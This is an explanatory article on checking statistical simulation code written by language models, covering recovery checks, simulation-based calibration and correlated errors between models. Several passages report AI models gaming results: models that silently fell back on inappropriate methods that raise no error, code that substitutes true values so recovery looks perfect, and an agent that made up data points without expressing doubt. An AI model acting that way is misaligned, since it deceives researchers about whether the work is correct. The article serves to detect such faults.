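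Pawel and colleagues recommend registering the plan beforehand. For a recovery check, the researcher can put the tolerance, the number of replications, the seeds and the rule for failed estimates in the specification before the model writes any code. If a larger run becomes necessary, it should start from a new seed. Pawel and colleagues explain that reusing the old seed repeats the earlier replications, so any unlucky results among them are counted again.

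Another safeguard is to keep the model that wrote the code from judging it. Hamdi and colleagues tried this with one model as coder and another as tester. The tester wrote tests from the specification without seeing the source code, and only the tester could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct, compared with 70 when Astra worked alone. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, compared with 74 for Fable alone. The models working alone could not run their code, so even the larger gain may not come from the separate tester.

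### When poor recovery is the finding

When a method is new, nobody knows how well it should recover the true values. Poor recovery may be the study's main result, and a researcher who keeps changing the code until the estimates look right could erase that result.

An old method for the Rasch model shows that a correct program can miss badly even with unlimited data. Joint maximum likelihood estimates every person's ability together with the item difficulties. Take a test with two items whose difficulties differ by d. People who get both right or both wrong provide no information about d. Among those who get exactly one right, the share who succeed on the easier item is

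1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The method places each of these people's abilities halfway between the two estimated difficulties. If the estimated difference is d̂, the predicted share is

1 / (1 + exp(−d̂/2))

The two shares are equal when d̂ = 2d, so the estimated difference is twice the true one, however many people take the test. With 20 items, the estimates are only about 5 percent too far apart.

A very large data set normally helps expose bugs, but here it would make correct code look wrong. A second, independently written program for the same method would also return the doubled difference, suggesting that the method causes the doubling. If the second program returned d instead, at least one program would contain a mistake or use a different method.

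rOpenSci acknowledges this difficulty in another of its standards, G5.4a. For new methods, it suggests testing simple cases or comparing several implementations. A researcher with a new estimator for the three-parameter model could begin by fixing the guessing parameter at zero, which turns the model into the two-parameter one. If the new method should then reduce to ordinary maximum likelihood, its estimates should match those of an established program on the same data. The next test could use a long exam and many examinees, provided that theory predicts good recovery there.

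The researcher would only then move towards the conditions of the study, changing one thing at a time. If recovery worsens gradually as the test gets shorter, the method is a likely cause. If recovery drops sharply as soon as the data include missing answers, the code that handles missing answers is the first place to look. That code did not run in the earlier checks, so they could not have revealed an error in it.

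If the result is still in doubt, White and colleagues suggest recoding the study in a different statistical package or having another person code it. They also suggest reproducing the results of a related published study with available code, then changing its settings step by step to match the new study. If the surprising result persists after careful checking, they advise considering that it may be genuine and the theory wrong.

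## What do calibration checks on Bayesian models add?

Psychometricians also fit their models with Bayesian software, which returns a distribution for each parameter. The analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each parameter value. Combining the two gives the posterior, which describes which values are plausible given the data. Most realistic models have no formula for the posterior, so the software produces a sample of values from it, called posterior draws.

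This section uses a small example whose posterior has a formula. A person's ability θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person's test score y equals θ plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior for θ is then normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is 0.71 and the 95 percent interval is y/2 ± 1.39.

### Why one true value is a weak test

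Suppose the true ability is 0 and the person gets an unusually lucky score of 3. A correct program's interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89, which misses the true value. Suppose a faulty program uses a variance of 10 instead of 1 for both the prior and the error. Its posterior has the same mean, 1.5, but a standard deviation of 2.24, so its interval runs from −2.88 to 5.88 and includes the true value. A researcher who ran only this test on both programs would reject the correct one and accept the faulty one.

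The example is adapted from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses a score of 2.1, for which the correct interval actually contains 0. It gives the posterior's standard deviation as 0.5, but 0.5 is the variance, a mistake programmers also make.

Repeating the test with the same true value doesn't fully solve the problem. The prior pulls every estimate towards 0, so the correct 95 percent interval contains the true ability 99.4 percent of the time if that ability is 0, 96 percent if it is 1 and 78 percent if it is 2. A researcher who fixed the ability at 2 and expected 95 percent would wrongly suspect a bug. Coverage is exactly 95 percent only on average over abilities drawn from the prior.

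That average is guaranteed, however, when the true values come from the prior and the data come from the model. Correct Bayesian inference is then "calibrated by construction", as *Simulation-Based Calibration* puts it in the user guide for Stan, a widely used language for Bayesian models. A correct Bayesian program should therefore pass this test at any sample size, whereas a correct maximum likelihood program can be biased in small samples.

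### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) turns the guarantee into a test. Here is one replication with nine posterior draws:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, say θ = 0.8.
2. Simulate data from it, say a score of 1.4.
3. Run the Bayesian program on the data and take M posterior draws. With M = 9, they might be −0.5, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9.
4. Count the draws below the true value. Five are below 0.8, so the rank is 5.
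5. Repeat many times, and test whether every rank from 0 to M is equally common.

If the program is right, the ranks should be uniform. Given the score, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior, and so are the program's nine draws, so the true value is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions.

The pattern of ranks also shows what kind of error the posterior has. The table gives the expected counts in the ability example for 1,000 replications with 999 posterior draws each. The ranks are divided into five equal groups.

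| Posterior | 0–199 | 200–399 | 400–599 | 600–799 | 800–999 | Shape of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Flat |
| Too high by 0.5 | 446 | 228 | 157 | 108 | 61 | Slopes down |
| Three times too narrow | 390 | 77 | 67 | 77 | 390 | U |
| Too wide (both variances 10) | 4 | 208 | 577 | 208 | 4 | Hump |

If the code were correct, chance variation in each count would be about 13 in either direction, so all three faults would be obvious. The last row shows the faulty program that passed the test with a single true value.

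Coverage is a coarser version of the same check because it only records whether the true value falls inside one interval. The ranks test intervals of every width at once. They would also reveal the reversed sign described earlier, because high difficulties would get high ranks and low difficulties would get low ones, producing a U-shaped histogram.

A U-shaped histogram can also be a false alarm. Most Bayesian software produces draws in a chain, with each draw resembling the one before. Such draws cluster together, so the true value falls above or below all of them too often. Talts and colleagues recommend thinning the chain, for example by keeping only every tenth draw, so that the remaining draws are nearly independent.

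The ranks can also help measure an error. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow in a model like the ability example. From the simulations alone, they calculated that it needed widening by a factor of about 3.1, and the widened 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95.2 percent of the time. The correction is meant for approximate algorithms known to understate uncertainty. If a coding mistake made the posterior too narrow, widening the intervals would conceal the mistake.

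### Tests with deliberate errors

The idea behind these checks predates their name. In *Getting it right* (2004), Geweke compared two ways of simulating parameters and data together. One is to draw parameters from the prior and then draw data from those parameters. The other is to alternate between drawing parameters with the program under test and drawing new data from those parameters. If the program is correct, both give the same distribution. Geweke used the comparison to find and correct errors in two published articles.

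In *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, Grosse (2013) explains why the alternating version is so sensitive. If a bug makes the estimate of the noise variance 1 percent too large, the next data set is slightly noisier, the next estimate is about 2 percent too large, and the error keeps growing. On real data, a 1 percent error would be almost impossible to see.

Geweke's test requires the researcher to change the program so that it redraws the data at every step, which some software does not allow. *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) proposed a test that leaves the program unchanged. The test draws true values from the prior, as SBC does, but records the share of posterior draws below the true value instead of the rank.

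The calibration check was tested on two models, first with correct code and then with four deliberate errors. The simple model describes measurements in six groups, and the complex one describes repeated blood measurements from a clinical trial. Each test used 20 replications with 5,000 posterior draws. The p-values include a Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Deliberate error | Smallest p-value |
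|---|---|---|
| Simple | Used the total sample size in place of each group's own | Practically 0 |
| Simple | Used 5 instead of 5² for a prior variance | 0.002 |
| Complex | Cubed the time variable instead of squaring it | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Complex | Treated correlated parameters as independent in the prior | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The test found all four errors and flagged none of the correct programs. The largest deviations were in the parameters closest to the mistake, which narrowed the search. When the error was a wrong sample size, a single replication put 15 of 16 p-values below 0.05. The method can therefore find realistic slips without much computing time, since the simple tests took about a minute each and the complex ones about two and a half hours. But the researchers chose the errors, and four are too few to estimate a detection rate.

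An ordinary recovery check can easily miss an error like the wrong prior variance. With plenty of data the prior hardly affects the posterior, so the very large data sets that help to expose other bugs would hide this one, even in SBC. A check on the prior needs small data sets, as well as settings that make the mistake visible. Cook and colleagues warn against "nice" numbers for fixed settings such as the prior's standard deviation, which stay the same when new true values are drawn. In the ability example the standard deviation is 1, so confusing it with the variance would have no effect.

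The 2006 version has a flaw that makes it reject correct programs. Its theory requires exact shares, but a finite sample gives only approximate ones, as the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) explains. Sometimes the draws are all above or all below the true value, so the share is exactly 0 or 1 and the test statistic is infinite. Talts and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary linear regression in Stan, which is known to be very accurate for that model, and it indicated serious problems. Replacing shares with ranks and thinning the chains removed the false alarm.

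They then planted an error by having the generator draw regression slopes with a standard deviation of 10 while the model code assumed 1. Over 10,000 replications, the ranks formed a clear U shape. The same regression also failed the check when they switched to a fast approximate algorithm, even though the model code was correct, so a failure can come from the algorithm as well as from a mistake in the code.

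### Code that ignores the data

A program can pass SBC even if a bug makes it ignore the data and return draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the draws, and the rank plot is flat. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that neither their method nor Geweke's would find this bug, and many later researchers treated this failure as an unavoidable limit of SBC.

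An ordinary recovery plot would reveal it. The posterior mean would be about 0 for everyone, whatever their true ability, so the points would lie on a horizontal line. Posterior means are therefore worth plotting against true values even when the ranks look good. The plot takes almost no extra work, because SBC has already produced all the numbers.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that SBC itself can catch the problem if it ranks something other than the parameters. The ranked quantity, which they call a test quantity, can depend on the data as well as the parameters. They mainly recommend the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole simulated data set given a parameter value. The researcher calculates it for the true value and for each posterior draw, then ranks the true value's likelihood among the others.

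In the ability example, a program that returns the prior would fail this check. The true ability produced the score, so the score is usually more likely under the true ability than under a random draw from the prior. On average, the true ability's likelihood exceeds that of 70 percent of the draws, compared with 50 percent for a correct program. With 999 draws, the average rank would be about 695 instead of 500.

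According to their analysis, an incorrect posterior can pass the check for a given test quantity in two ways. It can have the right distribution for that quantity but be wrong elsewhere, for example in how two parameters are correlated, or its errors can cancel exactly across data sets. The program that returns the prior is an example of the second. People with high scores get ranks that are too high and people with low scores get ranks that are too low, but the ranks look uniform when the two groups are combined. A test quantity that uses the data can stop the errors from cancelling.

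Modrák and colleagues also proved that, for any incorrect posterior, at least one such quantity fails, namely the ratio of the correct posterior density to the density that the program implements. SBC can therefore in principle detect any mismatch between the generator and the model code. However, the proof assumes unlimited simulations, and calculating the ratio requires the correct posterior, which the researcher normally doesn't have. The joint likelihood is a practical substitute, but it isn't guaranteed to detect every mismatch.

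A test of the calibration check used data simulated from a model with two correlated means, with a different fault in the program each time. Each data set had three observations, except in the fourth row.

| Fault in the posterior | Ranks of the two means | Ranks of the joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only small, occasional deviations | Only small, occasional deviations |
| Equals the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of replications |
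| Ignores 1 of 3 observations | Pass | Fail reliably after about 20 |
| Ignores 1 of 20 observations | Pass | Deviate only slightly after 1,000 |
| Treats the two means as uncorrelated | Pass | Fail quickly, before any other quantity |
| Has errors constructed to cancel across data sets | Pass | Fail eventually |
| Has a small random shift in each replication | Fail eventually | Fail noticeably sooner |

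The fault in the fourth row is the most worrying for psychometric code. A loop that stops one step early and leaves out the last of 1,000 examinees would barely change the posterior, and a check on the joint likelihood would almost certainly miss it. In the study, though, checking the likelihood of the ignored observation alone exposed the fault fairly quickly. A researcher who suspects such a bug could rank the likelihood of the first and last examinees' answers separately.

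Modrák and colleagues also tested code adapted from a discussion among Stan users. The code defines a set of proportions that add up to 1 and are in increasing order. They derived three versions, one of which had an exponent that was too small by 1. Its results were only somewhat biased, so a casual look would probably have raised no suspicion. SBC flagged this version but not the other two, and it flagged none of them after the exponent was corrected.

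This time the mistake affected the prior, so the smallest proportion and the prior density revealed it much sooner than the joint likelihood did. Modrák and colleagues recommend checking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities chosen for the model. Testing everything is not a good solution, because each additional quantity adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Finding the faulty part

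SBC checks whether the generator, the model code (the program's statement of the prior and likelihood) and the algorithm that produces the draws fit one another. A failure means that at least one of them does not fit the others, but not which one. Cook and colleagues presumed that the generator was correct, because simulating data is usually much easier than programming the analysis. That assumption is less safe when one language model has written both the generator and the analysis. The researcher can again use the substitutions described earlier, for example by checking the generator's averages against values calculated by hand, or by running a trusted algorithm on the same model code.

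The code that generates the test data also has to be separate from the program being checked. In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote Bayesian programs from neutral task descriptions, and 15 to 47 percent of the programs that ran were statistically wrong for the data. In a separate benchmark of 200 test cases with planted faults, simulation-based calibration (SBC) alone did not distinguish faulty programs from correct ones, flagging 5 percent of each.

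Xu and colleagues simulated the data from each program's own prior and likelihood, so a program that assumes a normal distribution is tested only on normal data and passes, even if the real data have extreme values. Cook and colleagues found all four of their errors because their generator still contained the correct model. A researcher who wants to test whether code follows a specification therefore needs to write the generator from the specification, not derive it from the model code. The check will still pass if the generator and the model code share the same wrong model, a problem the next section discusses.

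SBC also takes a lot of computing time, since every replication requires a full Bayesian analysis. If one analysis takes two minutes, 1,000 replications take about 33 hours on a single processor. But the replications can run in parallel, and judging by the deliberate errors above, 20 may be enough to find a serious mistake.

### Calibration for the data at hand

A researcher with real data may care less about the whole prior than about the parameter values that those data support. A program can pass SBC on average and still fail for those values, either because the problem affects only a small part of the prior or because errors in different parts cancel. It can also fail SBC yet work for those values, if the failures all come from parameter values that the data have ruled out.

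Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, proposed a version that concentrates on the relevant values. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the observed data and draw a "true" value from that posterior.
2. Simulate a new data set from this value.
3. Fit the model to the observed and the new data together.
4. Rank the "true" value among the draws from the combined fit, and repeat.

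The third step must include the observed data. Cai and colleagues show that, for the simple normal model, averaging over the posterior instead of the prior generally makes even exact inference look miscalibrated. In posterior SBC, the first posterior acts as the prior for the new data, so the original guarantee still holds.

Ordinary and posterior SBC can give opposite results. Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent ways of coding a model with 50 groups of five observations. Ordinary SBC found no problem with either after 500 replications. Posterior SBC showed that one was miscalibrated for a data set with large differences between groups, and the other for a data set with small differences. Stan's standard warnings also pointed to these problems, but did not show the direction or size of the bias.

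In a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC indicated a problem and posterior SBC did not. The prior allowed unrealistic populations that were hard for the algorithm to handle, and the historical data ruled these out. Posterior SBC was also faster, running 500 replications in 2.5 hours, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250.

Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model code is correct and look for failures of the algorithm. For AI-written code, ordinary SBC with a separate generator tests more directly whether the program follows its specification. Posterior SBC is useful afterwards for checking whether the program can be trusted on a particular data set.

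## Which deviations pass a recovery check?

A parameter-recovery check tests whether the code that generates the data and the code that estimates the parameters implement the same model. If they do, the estimator recovers the true values, even if that model differs from the one in the specification. A pass is therefore evidence that the code follows the specification only if someone derived the generator, the estimator or the expected answer from the specification independently of the rest of the code.

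The same limit applies to simulation-based calibration. Modrák and colleagues see two main uses for it, testing an algorithm and testing model code, and both require a generator that the researcher already trusts.

### The same mistake in both parts

Suppose a language model puts the unrequested constant 1.7 into both the generator and the estimator:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

The generator and the estimator both contain the factor of 1.7, so the estimator fits the data with the formula that produced them and recovers the true values of a and b. An item with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 comes back as 1.2 and 0.5, apart from sampling error, and bias, RMSE and coverage all look right. More replications, larger samples and better-chosen true values do not expose the factor, because both parts still use the same formula. If only the generator contained it, the estimated discriminations would be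 1.7 times too large.

The shared error still changes the study's results. Take n items that all have discrimination a and a difficulty equal to the test taker's ability. Under the specified model, the standard error of the ability estimate is about

2 / (a√n)

With 20 items and a = 1, the standard error is 0.45. With the constant in the code, it is 0.26, and 7 items are enough to reach 0.45. A researcher using this code to study how short a test can be would conclude that 7 items give the precision that actually requires 20. If the researcher later used the estimator on real answers that followed the specified model, every discrimination would be estimated at 0.59 times its true value.

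Avoiding duplicate code can make shared errors more likely. A well-organised script may define the response probability once and call that function from both the generator and the estimator, so any mistake in the function affects both. If the two formulas were written separately, they could differ, and the recovery check could then expose the mistake.

Comparing the code's output with a value calculated from the specification would reveal the constant. In the earlier example of an item with a = 1 and b = 1, about 30 percent of people should answer correctly, but with the constant only about 24 percent do.

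### True values that hide a mismatch

The true values can hide a disagreement between the generator and the estimator. As the previous section noted, a standard deviation of 1 hides a confusion with the variance. It also hides a confusion with the precision (1 divided by the variance), which some Bayesian software expects. Psychometricians usually set the standard deviation of abilities to 1, so the mistake may distort the results only in a later condition with a different value. If the standard deviation is 0.8, for example, the variance is 0.64 and the precision is 1.56.

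Other convenient choices have the same effect. In the table, c is the guessing parameter of the three-parameter model and L is the probability from the two-parameter formula.

| Convenient choice | Versions of the code that give the same result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1 | Using the standard deviation, the variance or the precision | 0.8 |
| Same discrimination for every item | Using the right item's discrimination or another item's | A different value for each item |
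| Guessing parameter of 0.5 | c + (1 − c)L or c + cL | 0.2 |
| Parameter of 2 | Squaring or doubling it | 1.3 |
| Two abilities with a correlation of 0 | Including the correlation or leaving it out | 0.4 |

Before choosing true values, a researcher can list the likely misreadings of each entry in the specification and work out what number each would produce. If two readings give the same number, the check needs a different true value. This works only for mismatches between the simulator and the fitting code, since no choice of values can reveal a mistake that both share.

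### Right values from the wrong method

Code can pass a recovery check even if it uses a different estimator from the one the specification asks for. With enough data, any consistent estimator, meaning one that gets closer to the truth as the data grow, will recover the true values.

For example, suppose the specification asks for maximum likelihood estimates of ability, with the item parameters known. Under the two-parameter model, this method gives more weight to items with high discrimination. The code instead finds the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number, which weights all items equally. For a person with ability 0 who takes 40 items of difficulty 0, half with a discrimination of 0.5 and half with a discrimination of 2, both methods are essentially unbiased. The standard error is about 0.22 for maximum likelihood and 0.25 for the code's method.

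If the program calculates its standard errors correctly for the method it actually uses, coverage will look right too. The RMSE would be slightly too high, but the researcher would notice only if they knew what RMSE maximum likelihood should achieve. A very large data set helps to expose other mistakes, but here it would make the two methods' estimates almost identical.

This substitution does more damage in a study that compares methods. If the specification asks for both maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method, but the code runs maximum likelihood under both names, both will show good recovery, and the study would report that the two methods perform equally well.

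### Steps that the check does not cover

A recovery check tests only the steps that lead from true values to estimates, which leaves much of a simulation study unchecked. In the first section's study of shortening a certification exam, for example, code that ignores the test length and always simulates 300 items will recover the abilities well in every condition. The study would then appear to show that shortening the exam does not reduce accuracy.

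Code that runs 50 replications instead of the specified 500 would also pass a recovery check with a generous tolerance. The average error is still close to its expected value, but its Monte Carlo standard error is about 3.2 times as large.

A recovery check that runs only the estimator can't catch mistakes in the reporting code, which runs after estimation. Suppose a method's estimates have a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the RMSE is 0.5. If the code prints the standard deviation under the heading "RMSE", the table will show 0.4 and make the method look better than it is.

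### True values that leak into the analysis

A simulation program contains the true parameter values, and these can reach the estimator in several ways, including as starting values. Most estimators search for the best-fitting parameters step by step, and starting the search at the true values saves time. But if the search stops immediately, perhaps because of a faulty stopping rule, the program returns the true values it started from and recovery looks perfect.

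To prevent crashes, a model may also write code that substitutes the true value whenever estimation fails. Each failure then counts as an estimate with no error, so the more often estimation fails, the further the reported RMSE falls below the RMSE among the replications that worked. If half the replications fail, the reported figure is only 71 percent of the RMSE among the rest.

In Bayesian code, the true values can leak into the estimates through the prior. In the ability example from the previous section, the estimate lies halfway between the prior mean and the person's score. If the code centres each person's prior on that person's true ability instead of on 0, the error in each estimate is half the error in that person's score. The estimates are unbiased for everyone, but the method cannot work on real data, where nobody knows the true abilities.

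Recovery that is too good can reveal a leak. In the one-question example with 1,000 people, sampling error alone should make the estimates miss the true value by about 0.065. If the estimates from all 100 replications miss by less than 0.001, the program is almost certainly not estimating from the data. A check therefore needs a lower limit on the RMSE as well as an upper one.

Some specifications give the estimator the true values of some parameters. The exam study, for example, fixed the item difficulties at their true values because it was only about abilities. This is not a deviation, but good recovery in such a study does not show whether the code can estimate difficulties.

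### Errors in the specification

Code that follows a wrong specification exactly will also be wrong. In the earlier case from *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, for example, an agent reproduced an omission from a published paper.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory asked Claude Code to implement a model of how an irradiated ceramic releases tritium when heated. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that most designs for fusion power plants would use as fuel. Radiation creates defects in the ceramic that trap tritium, and heating gradually removes these defects. Without the term for this removal, the simulation kept too much tritium trapped and did not respond properly to the loss of defects.

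The incomplete equation would probably have passed a recovery check. A researcher could choose trapping rates, simulate tritium release with that equation, fit the same equation to the simulated data and get the rates back. According to the paper, automated checks alone had not found the omission. It was found by human reviewers who were looking for faults and could reason beyond the source. This is only one case. The paper also calls the flaw in the source an ambiguity in one place and an omission in another, so it's unclear how much of the mistake was the agent's.

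Comparing a simulation with real measurements provides outside evidence, but that evidence is weaker if the parameters were fitted to the same measurements. Here, fitting reduced the difference between simulated and measured tritium release from 23.1 to 9.2 percent. In general, such fitting can partly compensate for a missing term.

A recovery check cannot detect errors in the real data, because it replaces those data with artificial data. In the project's second case, the researchers asked an agent to read measurements off a published graph. The agent ignored some data points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the researchers eventually read the graph by hand.

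### Does a second model make the check independent?

Having different models write the generator and the estimator can reduce shared errors. Engineers tried a similar idea long before language models with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer compares the outputs. Some advocates argued that this would also simplify testing, because engineers could run two versions on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed. A recovery check relies on the same reasoning, which holds only if separate authors rarely make the same mistake.

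*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The experiment then ran all 27 versions on a million more.

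The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had carefully revised it after an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

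*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 test cases. On the million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

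Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The faulty programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would therefore wrongly conclude that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

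Programs written by different agent systems or in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had both failed at least once. Among pairs from the same agent system, 65 percent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems. Still, having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparing any faulty program with one of them would have exposed its mistakes.

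Studies of other tasks also find that models make many of the same mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. On average, 66 percent of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. Voting among five programs gave 44 percent of the improvement that would be possible if failures were independent, or 24 percent if all five programs came from the same model. Asking for an unconventional solution had almost no effect. A researcher who asks the same model to write the estimator "in a different way" is therefore unlikely to get much independence between the versions.

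The evidence conflicts on whether better models make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses, and this agreement was higher among more accurate models. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Their study is more relevant here because it concerns code, but it did not include the largest models.

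Low correlation also matters less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The experiment tested 15 models on true and false statements, using the models' internal activity to determine which statements each accepted. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When the internal activity was read a different way, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

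The formula can also describe a shared error in a recovery check. The table shows the chance that the generator and the estimator both contain a particular mistake, such as the constant 1.7. The correlations come from a different task, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Chance of the mistake in each part | Correlation | Chance that both parts contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
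| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

In this example, halving the error rate helps more than switching to a model from another family. A weaker second model could make things worse if its higher error rate outweighs the benefit of lower correlation.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. That is only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Models that fail on the same problem may still give different wrong answers, and a recovery check could then expose the difference.

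A second model can also review the code instead of writing half of it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song Tae-Eun (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7 percent of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside reviewers, so the gain may have come from the second reviewer's ability rather than from using a different model.

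Whether a review helps can depend on which model does it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 faulty programs by GPT-5.5 and broke 5 that had worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13.

A model's independence also depends on what it has already seen. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. The tests detected about 14 percent of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and about 25 percent when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Showing a model both the description and the code was barely better than showing it only the code, which suggests the models relied mainly on the code once they had it.

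This suggests writing the generator for a recovery check from the specification, in a new session that does not contain the estimator. That would remove one source of shared error, though the generator and estimator could still reflect the same misreading of the specification. Even the tests from new conversations missed three quarters of the faults, although Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect.

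## What has comparing results shown when models wrote the simulations?

The closest direct evidence comes from a psychometrics preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Psychometric Simulation Studies in R*, in which researchers had four language models write complete R code for two published simulation studies. Experts reviewed the code, and the researchers also ran it and compared the results with the published ones. The comparison exposed faults that the experts had missed.

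### The two studies that the models reproduced

The models were Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT-5.1 Thinking, all about a year old. Their instructions followed ADEMP, a planning scheme that Siepe and colleagues turned into a template. One published study was about factor analysis and the other was about item response trees.

Factor analysis looks for unobserved quantities, called factors, that explain why people who give high answers to some questions also tend to give high answers to others. With a single factor, a person's answer to question j is

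xⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

where η (eta) is the person's level on the factor, λ (lambda) is the question's loading, meaning how strongly the answer depends on the factor, and ε is everything else. If the answers and the factor all have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. A simulation study might set the loadings, generate answers and see how well an analysis estimates them.

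An item response tree splits one answer into a series of smaller decisions. Take a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a common version of the tree, the person first decides whether to give the neutral answer. If not, they decide whether to agree or disagree, and then whether to do so strongly. Each decision has its own formula, similar to the two-parameter model, and can depend on a different trait. If someone has a 20 percent chance of answering neutrally, a 70 percent chance of agreeing otherwise and a 40 percent chance of choosing the strong version, the probability of "strongly agree" is

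0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224

To fit the model, a program recodes each answer as up to three yes-or-no decisions:

| Answer | Neutral? | Agrees? | Strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | – | – |
| Agree | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strongly agree | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dashes appear because someone who answers neutrally never reaches the other two decisions, not because data were lost. Code that filled the dashes with zeros would run, but it would count every neutral answer as a disagreement. In the example, the estimated chance of agreeing would fall from 70 to 56 percent.

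### What the experts saw and what they missed

All four models wrote plausible, well-structured code. Most did well on the factor analysis study, where overall performance did not differ significantly between models. The code for the item response trees had more fundamental problems. This may be because trees involve more steps than a basic factor analysis and models probably have fewer examples to learn from, but comparing two studies can't establish the reason.

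The experts consistently rated the code for estimating the model and calculating the performance measures lower than the code's structure and data generation. This is mildly encouraging for recovery checks because they test estimation directly, but a check that stops at the estimates does not cover the performance measures.

Some faults showed up only when the results were compared. For example, most of the models had "cheated", as the researchers put it, by falling back on inappropriate methods that produced no error message but were incorrect, such as simple imputation instead of expectation-maximization.

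Simple imputation fills each gap in the data with a single value, such as the average of the other answers. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess at the parameters and uses it, along with the observed answers, to estimate the missing values and their uncertainty. It then re-estimates the parameters and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Psychometricians use EM to handle missing answers and to fit item response models, in which abilities are never observed.

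Programmers often add a fallback of this sort to a simulation so that a single failed estimation does not stop a run of thousands. A reader can see the fallback in the code, but it can be hard to tell how often it runs. If a script fills the gaps with averages whenever its EM routine fails, for example, that might happen in one replication out of a thousand, or in every one because the call to the routine contains a mistake.

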